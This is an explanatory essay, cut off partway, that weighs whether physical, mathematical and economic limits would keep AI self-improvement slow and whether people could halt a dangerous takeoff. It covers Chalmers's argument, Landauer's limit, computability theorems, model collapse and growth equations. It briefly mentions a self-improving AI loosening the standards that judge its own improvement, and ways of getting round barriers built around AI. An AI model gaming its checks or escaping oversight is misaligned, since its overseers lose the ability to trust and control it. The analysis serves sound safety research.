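# Limits on AI self-improvement: would they keep the gap between machines and humans safe, and could a dangerous takeoff be stopped?

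## What is the argument from natural limits, and what would it have to show?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better still at that work, so that progress in AI keeps accelerating. The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many writers who quote the passage leave out that condition, but Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a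 Singularity* includes it.

An explosion needs Good's step to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a chain of AI systems, each creating a successor that is better at AI research than itself. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. People in the field define its boundary differently. Forethought includes cases where humans still do almost everything, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human in the loop. RSI began years ago by Forethought's definition but has not begun by Anthropic's, though it is no longer remote. In September 2026, Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* reported that Anthropic's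 model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, where "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level, whether it takes weeks or decades. The intelligence gap is the difference between what the best AI systems can do and what the best-equipped humans can do.

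According to the argument from natural limits, AI will help to build AI, but nothing very alarming will follow. Two master's students, Arifette and Dabert, give a short version in a post on the forum LessWrong. They argue that chips and the energy supply both run into physical limits, and that hardware improves more slowly than software. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so a self-improving AI may level off as it approaches a ceiling on its ability. They add that regulators, ethical scruples and markets slow progress too.

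### Five claims

Laid out in full, the reassurance has five parts:

1. Limits on intelligence, or on its improvement, exist.
2. They bind early, or they make progress slow.
3. So the intelligence gap stays small, or grows slowly.
4. A gap of that size is not dangerous.
5. If it did become dangerous, people could stop the process.

Almost nobody denies that limits exist, but the argument depends on where they lie relative to human ability, and we can't infer that from their existence alone. The speed of light, for example, limits how fast anything can travel, yet an airliner flying at less than a millionth of that speed is still far faster than a horse.

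Walsh (2016), a sceptic, lists physical laws that will constrain any thinking machine in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, but grants that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is at or near the limit. He adds that there is equally little reason to suppose the limit lies far above us. Proponents of an intelligence explosion see some reason to think it does. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently hit an upper bound. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a short list of replies to objections, states more bluntly that physical limits exist but easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system.

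A sceptic can also argue from diminishing returns, without appealing to physics. Walsh suggests that if each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, the system could improve forever without ever exceeding double its original intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink, so diminishing returns alone do not imply one. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on) as a counterexample, since its terms shrink towards zero but its sum grows without bound.

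Yampolskiy's example doesn't show that growth without a ceiling would be fast, though. A system that followed the harmonic series would need more than twelve thousand generations to reach ten times its starting level. A sceptic could therefore be wrong that self-improvement has a ceiling and still be right that it would be slow.

Anyone who argues that limits would keep self-improvement slow also needs to say how slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He uses the figure to show that even rapid exponential growth often falls short of what people mean by an explosion. People worried about the gap can cite the same figure, since machines would become a thousand times more intelligent, on whatever scale makes sense of that phrase, in the time it takes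 a child to grow up.

The gap could matter even if it eventually stopped growing. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) require only a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human level. They estimate that if the 1,000-fold gain were entirely in speed of thought, a machine could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. A limit just above that level would rule out unlimited growth, but showing that the gap is harmless would still require evidence about what a given lead in ability lets its holder do.

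The claim that people could stop the process is separate from the claims about natural limits. If governments or companies could reliably impose a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the training or research use of more capable AI, the height of the limits would hardly matter. The idea is older than Good's paper. In a 1951 radio address, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in an essay for OpenMind, Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Refuting either defence would leave the other intact, though limits that slowed a takeoff would also give people longer to act.

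### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Good's argument is a few sentences long. Chalmers, a philosopher, rebuilt it so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, and qualifies each with the words "absent defeaters", meaning roughly that nothing such as a disaster or a ban gets in the way:

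1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion, with the same qualification, is that AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a takeoff lasting thirty years would be consistent with the argument.

Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI on the prospect of simulating a brain and on the fact that blind evolution has already produced intelligence once. The step to AI+ relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve. For example, a learning algorithm good enough to reach human level will probably have a better version. The step to AI++ puts Good's reasoning in the form of an induction. Some system will be the first to be more intelligent than its creator, by an amount δ. If every system can create a successor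 at least δ more intelligent than itself, repeating this enough times produces AI++.

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion then depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says this thesis is the most promising place to resist the argument. Suppose a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would total about 21%, and there would be no explosion. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among humans. He points to Turing, who gave the world the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This comparison is suggestive, but it is between people who share one kind of brain, so it cannot show how intelligence affects design ability far above the human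 range. A more useful point for his case is that the thesis need not hold indefinitely. A hundred or so steps might be enough, and a physical limit beyond them would not affect the argument.

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into three kinds: structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and defeaters. Natural limits, such as limits on intelligence and diminishing returns, are structural obstacles, meaning that the capacity for runaway improvement is missing. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, doesn't also improve the abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Reed (2026) raises a current version of this concern in *The Goodhart Singularity*, which argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. Defeaters stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they do have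 to create intelligent systems. The main examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which includes deliberate halts. Chalmers admits that shortages of energy or money are hard to classify, since one could say either that they block a capacity or that the capacity was never there.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and criticized it in a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers would not define his terms and that the phrase "absent defeaters" excuses every premise from anything that might prevent it from coming true. The written version answers the second complaint. It does not count diminishing returns as a defeater, so if diminishing returns prevented an explosion, the argument would be false rather than merely inapplicable.

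Chalmers thought defeaters were a more serious obstacle to self-improving AI than limits were. He thought the most likely defeater was that people would lack the will to build it or would want to prevent it, but he was not confident that prevention could last. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to block such AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first.

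### Who attacks which link

Walsh, a computer scientist, gives the best-known list of doubts. A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, so intelligence takes more than speed. Human intelligence is one point on a long spectrum, and there is no special reason for runaway growth to begin there. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Successive improvements bring smaller gains. Physics limits intelligence, and undiscovered regularities of complex systems may limit it too. Some problems can't be solved by any computer, however powerful. Most of these points concern whether progress would stop early or come slowly. None of them shows that machines will stay near human level, and Walsh doesn't think they will. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

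*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) called these arguments far from conclusive, and Yampolskiy answers them one by one with mixed success. His only reply to the dog example is that a few thousand years of training might be enough. He thinks the distinction between doing a task and improving at it is probably the strongest objection. Walsh supported it by pointing out that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance in the algorithms had come from human effort. That observation is out of date now that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's model research, but the distinction survives in a narrower form. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that nearly all of them study systems improving against a fixed outside measure of success, with humans auditing the results. They also warn that the most advanced work happens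 inside companies, and outsiders can see only what the companies publish.

Thorstad disputes how fast AI would improve. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for sustained, accelerating growth beyond it. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that gains run out early. He reckons that if the difficulty of designing intelligence rises with the square of the intelligence sought, an AI twice as capable as its makers could at best double its own capability, and he cites Intel as a feedback loop that never led to runaway growth. François Chollet, an AI researcher, doubts that brainpower is the bottleneck. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence depends on its situation and that the environment currently limits it more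 than the brain does. If that is right, a better brain on its own gains little, which would help to keep the gap between machines and humans small and harmless.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is among those who expect danger, mainly attacks the claim that progress would be slow. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thinks it highly likely that a takeoff would be either fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, lasting months or years. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom also denies that human ability is close to the upper limit of intelligence. Brundage reports in *superintelligence review* that Bostrom thinks the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.

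Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the idea that the gap is harmless. Chollet had mocked believers in an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a superpower that lets its owners reshape their surroundings. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answers that this is "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". The comparison shows that some gaps in intelligence confer overwhelming power, but not how wide a gap has to be to do so.

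### The charge that people would act too late

Critics of the last claim argue that the time for stopping AI would be short and that people would recognize it too late, but they seldom say that stopping AI is physically impossible. Bostrom wrote in 2002, in a passage Walsh quotes, that the period in which machines and humans are roughly matched "will likely be brief", and that soon afterwards humans could no longer compete intellectually. If so, the most obvious warning, machines drawing level with people, would come when little time remained. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that he expects the pace to rise because AI works much faster than humans do, so the more of the research it takes over, the faster the research goes.

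Anthropic makes a parallel argument about institutions. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Ways of verifying arms treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic says "we don't have that long". One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change which company is in front.

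The objection depends on how long people would have between recognising a dangerous takeoff and losing the power to stop it, compared with how long they would need to agree on a halt and enforce it. Loosemore and Goertzel contrast a first human-level system that doubles its intelligence in two months with one that takes five years. If the doubling time stayed constant, a thousandfold rise would take twenty months in the first case and fifty years in the second. The objection looks very hard to answer if the rise takes twenty months, but it loses most of its force if the rise takes fifty years.

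## What limits do physics and mathematics set?

Limits can keep the gap between machines and humans small only if they lie close to where machines are now. That distance is easy to calculate for one limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit always requires energy. The bit could be 0 or 1 before the erasure but can only be 0 afterwards, and this loss of information must be offset by heat released into the surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase at most roughly 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

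Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this to calculate a ceiling on the energy efficiency of chips. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to produce one 8-bit number discards at least 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule by 10 bits per operation gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, so the ceiling is about three million times as high, a difference of 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

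Ten erasures per operation is probably too few. A conventional 8-bit multiplier contains about 300 logic gates, and if each gate erased one bit, the ceiling would drop by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which still leaves five. But the ceiling could also be higher, because Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle go below it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips of the present kind have room to improve about 200-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. The rest, which is most of the distance to the ceiling, would need a different technology.

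### Heat, distance and energy

Every joule that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the fraction of power left for computing as C/(1 + C), where C is the number of joules of heat that a cooling plant removes for each joule it consumes. With C at 4, cooling takes a fifth of the power, which is not negligible but is small compared with factors of a million. They add that a data centre can work no faster than its slowest supply allows, so extra power doesn't help once memory or network connections can't deliver data quickly enough.

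Heat also limits how tightly engineers can pack chips, since a block's volume grows faster than the surface through which heat escapes. Spreading the chips out makes signals travel further. A signal in optical fibre takes about five microseconds to cover a kilometre, during which a two-gigahertz chip goes through ten thousand cycles. So a very large computer can't work as one tightly coordinated unit at the speed of its parts. Even so, a computer a kilometre wide could pass a message from end to end some 200 times faster than a signal can cross a human brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so that crossing takes a millisecond or more. For machines small enough to avoid the delay, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports Bostrom's argument that thought could run up to a million times faster than ours.

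The ultimate physical limits are much further away. Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd derived theirs from quantum mechanics and the energy contained in matter, and both allow about 10⁵⁰ operations a second per kilogram. That is more than thirty orders of magnitude beyond any existing chip.

Energy supply would become a limit sooner. Davidson and colleagues estimate that data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips used about 0.1 to 0.3%. Their share could grow a hundredfold, to 10 to 30%. Solar power on Earth could then raise the whole economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by about 300,000, which they round down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's entire output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

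These statements cover what physics permits and set aside human objections. A 3,000-fold increase in the energy supply would take about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and it is hard to imagine people agreeing to that. A much smaller expansion, in which the energy supply grows tenfold and AI's share of it grows a hundredfold, would still give AI a thousand times as much energy.

### Adding up the room

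Davidson and colleagues express all the gains in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Their estimates, as of February 2025, were these:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) | The most efficient learning possible, judged from the brain |
| Chip technology | 2 with present kinds of chip, 6 in all | Landauer's limit |
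| Chip production | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space | Energy supply |

Better software alone would therefore multiply effective compute by about 10¹³. Adding better chip technology would raise that to about 10¹⁹, and adding more chip production would raise it to about 10²⁴ on Earth, or 10³³ with all of the sun's energy.

The software figure is the largest item and the least certain. It starts from their estimate that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for some thirty years. Nobody has measured the brain's rate in such units, so the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The second input is a guess that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, which assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one of GPT-6's operations were worth one of the brain's, its training would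 be 100,000 times less efficient than a human upbringing, which implies at least five orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

They then add between 4 and 12 more for improving on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and the material they learn from could be much better. Brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and people can pool what they know only through language. The brain is also a product of evolution, which searches blindly. Adding 4 to 12 to the earlier 5 gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

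The guess about GPT-6 can now be compared with what happened. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations. One more step gives 10²⁹ for GPT-6. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, though it expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in the same month as the estimates. By mid-2026 the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would take a little over three years to get from Grok 4 to 10²⁹.

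Data-centre capacity supports the same conclusion. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month, and expected the record to more than double by the end of 2026. A budget of 10²⁹ operations equals roughly 5,000 such runs, which would take one site about ten years at 40 a month. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and however much compute it used to train them, the total can't have been anywhere near 10²⁹ operations.

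So the guess was probably about two orders of magnitude too high. Using 10²⁷ instead lowers the software range to between 7 and 15, with a midpoint of 11. The weakest step is the allowance for improving on the brain, which came from work that Davidson had not yet published. Its uncertainty spans a factor of a hundred million, which is larger than the correction. Davidson and colleagues call the exercise "a rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

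If the weakest step in the argument fails completely and human learning is already as efficient as learning can be, software would have about three orders of magnitude of improvement left on the corrected figure. Chips would still have up to six and production several more, so hardware and software together would have a lot of room. But a software intelligence explosion, driven by better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed, depends heavily on that step being right. Three orders of magnitude is about one and a half jumps on the old GPT pattern, while eleven is more than five.

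These physical limits don't determine how much ability each tenfold increase in computing power would add, and progress could level off well below them for other reasons. But the limits are so far above the human level that physics alone is unlikely to hold machines near it.

### What the theorems forbid

Sceptics also appeal to mathematical limits, which apply to a computer of any size. The oldest is the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a tester could do this, someone could write a program that runs the tester on the new program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The tester would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

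Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program does, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Being very intelligent is one such property. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, all search methods, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy uses these results to argue that self-improvement is limited, although he defended the prospect of a singularity against Walsh in 2017. A self-improving system has to test its redesigned code, and by Rice's theorem no test can tell whether an arbitrary program is intelligent. Searching the space of all possible minds is hopeless too, because without prior information no method beats guessing. He also cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic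 can't prove its own soundness. An AI that required proof before each change could therefore never certify a successor that reasons by the same rules.

These theorems all rule out guarantees that cover every case, but self-improvement doesn't need such guarantees. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that the halting problem is much less of a limit once a program may answer "don't know". Software engineers already use analysis tools of that kind. A self-improving system has to understand only the programs it is working on, and when it can't, it can try a different design. Yampolskiy grants that Rice's theorem is not an obstacle for programs designed for a purpose. The no-free-lunch theorems matter little for a similar reason, since the problems people care about have regularities that learning can exploit, unlike a random sample of all possible problems.

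Löb's theorem concerns proof, but AI companies test whether a new model is better than the old one instead of proving it. Testing leaves room for mistakes, and Yampolskiy's practical worries about it are more convincing than his theorems. A new version may be stronger at chess and weaker at poker, with no obvious way to say which version is more intelligent. Nobody has a good method for measuring intelligence above the human range. Small errors that do no visible harm could build up over many generations, as mutations do, until the system breaks down or misjudges its own successors. Any of these problems could slow or spoil self-improvement, but experiments would have to show how much.

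He also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program that can't solve some problem rewrites itself into a version that can. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the starting assumption. But by the same reasoning, a student who can't solve an equation today will never learn to. The argument establishes only that the ability was latent in the starting program, and it might still take years of computation to bring it out.

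A bound that Yampolskiy reports from Mahoney has much the same flaw. If a program rewrites itself n times with no outside input, anyone could reconstruct the result from the original program and the number n. The result therefore contains at most about log n bits more information than the original, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. But a program can gain abilities without gaining information in this sense. The factors of a large number are fully determined by the number, so working them out adds no information, yet people who do the work can then do things they couldn't do before.

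The survey by Chen and colleagues includes a newer result of this kind, which says that no finite amount of internal revision can move a system into a higher class of computability. That would require access to something that computers can't compute. There is no evidence that human brains have such access either, so the result has no bearing on the gap between people and machines.

### Learning from one's own output

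Companies increasingly train language models on text that models wrote. An earlier version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) claimed to prove that a model must degenerate as the share of fresh outside data in its training falls to zero. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as proof that unbounded self-improvement is impossible unless the system receives a continuing outside signal or builds explicit symbolic models of the world. The current version makes a narrower, more convincing claim.

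If a model trains its successor purely by imitation, the best possible outcome is an exact copy, because the training penalises every difference between the two. Other kinds of self-improvement can work at first and then stop. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

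In practice even the copy is imperfect, because each generation learns from only a finite sample of the last one's output and misses some of the rarer things in it. In Zenil's simple model, a generation that learns from N samples loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With a thousand samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 700 generations.

Outside data can repair this, sometimes even when their share of each update falls towards zero. If they make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on, the model still converges on the truth. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, half of the original error remains forever. In this calculation, the error disappears only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. A share that falls towards zero therefore does not by itself prevent convergence,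 contrary to the claim in the first version.

The outside signal can also come from sources other than human writing. A proof checker can reject a bad proof regardless of how the model rates it. The rules of Go determine the winner even when a program learns only from games it generates itself. Timing code or running an experiment can provide a signal too. AI developers routinely use such signals, so they have little reason to build the kind of loop that Zenil's result rules out.

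The remaining part of the argument is a worry about how a system would test its own improvement. A fixed score works for chess, but a system that improves in every area would eventually have to revise the standards it uses to judge improvement, and it might make them easier to pass without getting any better. Zenil says that a system would count against the thesis if it learned only from its own output, with no independent checks, and kept making externally verifiable discoveries in changing fields. The argument doesn't rule out a system designing better experiments as it becomes more capable, and Zenil accepts that this could itself be a source of positive feedback.

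### Ruling out infinity

Jafari and colleagues ask when capability could become infinite in a finite time, a "singularity" in the strict mathematical sense. Suppose capability, I, grows at the rate a × Iᵖ, where p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth and a depends on resources such as power and data. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite after a time I₀¹⁻ᵖ / (a(p − 1)), where I₀ is the starting level. With I₀ = 1, p = 2 and a = 0.5 per year, that takes two years. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, capability remains finite at all times.

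Physical limits restrict the value of a. Jafari and colleagues derive bounds on it from power, cooling and bandwidth, and they propose that operators estimate p from their own records of capability and resources. In their equations, a fixed power budget excludes a blow-up only if the exponent is also 1 or less.

Ruling out infinite capability in finite time is much less reassuring than it sounds. With p = 1 and a = 5 per year, the conditions hold and there is no singularity, but capability still grows a thousandfold in under seventeen months.

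Physics rules out a literal infinity. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding before some fixed date. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, this happens because each generation of AI takes less time than the last. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, the infinite series finishes within two years. Now suppose no generation can take less than a day. That minimum rules out the singularity, but it doesn't slow progress until the tenth generation, almost two years in. If each generation doubles capability, the system is by then 512 times as capable as at the start, and it doubles again every day until it meets some other limit. Real generations take far longer than a day because chips and training runs take time, and those delays are much better grounds for expecting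 a slow takeoff than the absence of a singularity.

Chen and colleagues count the work of Zenil and of Jafari and colleagues among the formal results that support the sceptics. They also note that none of these results limits what could happen if people keep choosing the research directions while AI does more and more of the work.

### Hard problems

Complexity theory studies problems that computers can solve, but perhaps too slowly to be useful. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. It is one of a large class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that always gives the exact answer in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

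If running time doubles with every added city, extra computing power adds few cities to the problem a machine can solve in the same time. The 6.5 orders of magnitude between present chips and Landauer's limit would add about 21. All 33 orders of magnitude, which would require the sun's whole output, would add about 110.

Naam's argument that gains run out early rests partly on problems like these. Adams (2026) makes a recent version of it in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that a superintelligence would face hard problems everywhere, as we do, and that no amount of cleverness would get round them. Cryptography already protects secrets by forcing an attacker to solve a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, and Adams suggests building barriers around AI in the same way.

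The fullest reply is Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which breaks the argument into steps and disputes most of them. It points out that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise argues that NP-hardness rules out a fully general method that handles arbitrary instances, but that practical problems rarely demand one. People have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities exactly, because those problems were not the worst possible ones. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest. Naam's own example of a very hard problem was protein folding. Exact simulation is still out of reach, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins well without it.

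Branwen also points out that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. It describes how running time grows as a problem gets larger, and two solvers whose running times grow at the same rate can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. Naam's calculations also assume a fixed amount of hardware, but a capable AI could earn or build more. And even a small advantage in solving problems may bring a large advantage in the world, which complexity theory doesn't measure.

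Cryptography partly supports Adams's view. An AI probably can't break a sound cipher by thinking harder, but a mathematical barrier only stops attacks on the mathematics. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency got at encrypted data without solving the hard problem, by intercepting computers in the post, planting flaws in software, tapping cables and stealing keys.

The larger difficulty for the argument is that hard problems are hard for humans too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, and could do so without solving every NP problem efficiently. The size of the gap depends on the problems that better methods can help with, not on the worst cases.

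Mathematical research illustrates the difference, since no program can settle every mathematical question and a blind search for a proof or a counterexample can go on forever. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about which systems of polynomials have a polynomial inverse. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it can be checked extremely quickly, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

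## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Physics leaves plenty of room for better AI, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. When AI does the research, each improvement also enlarges the research workforce. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) show how these two effects compete by imagining an AI that can do every part of AI research. This AI writes one paper a month, and the progress from two papers doubles its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies.

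If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen, two copies finish the second in three months and four copies finish the third in four and a half. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the number of copies, which doubles each time.

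### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this kind of race in 1995, as a description of technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to 1/A^β, so it falls as A rises. Jones argued that technology has kept growing exponentially because the population has too.

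AI could expand the supply of researchers much faster than population growth does. If AI does all the research, L equals the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A turns this into a percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) as long as the stock of chips stays fixed. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns ratio, λ/β, is how many times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and growth accelerates when this ratio is above 1.

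Most papers on the subject call the returns ratio r. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β, so readers can easily confuse them. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 but Ord's exponent is 1.1.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient:

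| λ | β | Returns ratio | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 100 months |

So passing the threshold need not cause an overnight explosion. With a ratio of 1.2, the thousandfold gain takes almost four years, compared with five under steady exponential growth. The equation reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, but software would use up its estimated 13 orders of magnitude of room for improvement a few months before that.

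The speed depends on both the ratio and how much researchers duplicate each other's work. With no duplication (λ = 1), the ten doublings take 38 months at a ratio of 1.2 and 148 months at a ratio of 0.8. Duplication brings both cases closer to steady exponential growth. Eth and Davidson expect AIs doing research to duplicate less work than people do, because AIs can share databases and run copies of one another.

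How long the first doubling takes matters at least as much. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two because the research workforce would suddenly be much larger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reckon that a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems.

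In one of Eth and Davidson's illustrations, the first doubling takes a month and nobody duplicates effort. With a returns ratio of 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months if nothing else limited progress. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. They call this a fizzle, but it still produces a roughly 30-fold improvement in the first year, which they think is roughly comparable to the present annual gain from software and hardware together. The AI would also start that year far more capable than today's.

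So even if a sceptic showed that the ratio is below 1, progress could still be fast before it eventually slowed. Ord makes the related point that if automation made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What falling research productivity shows

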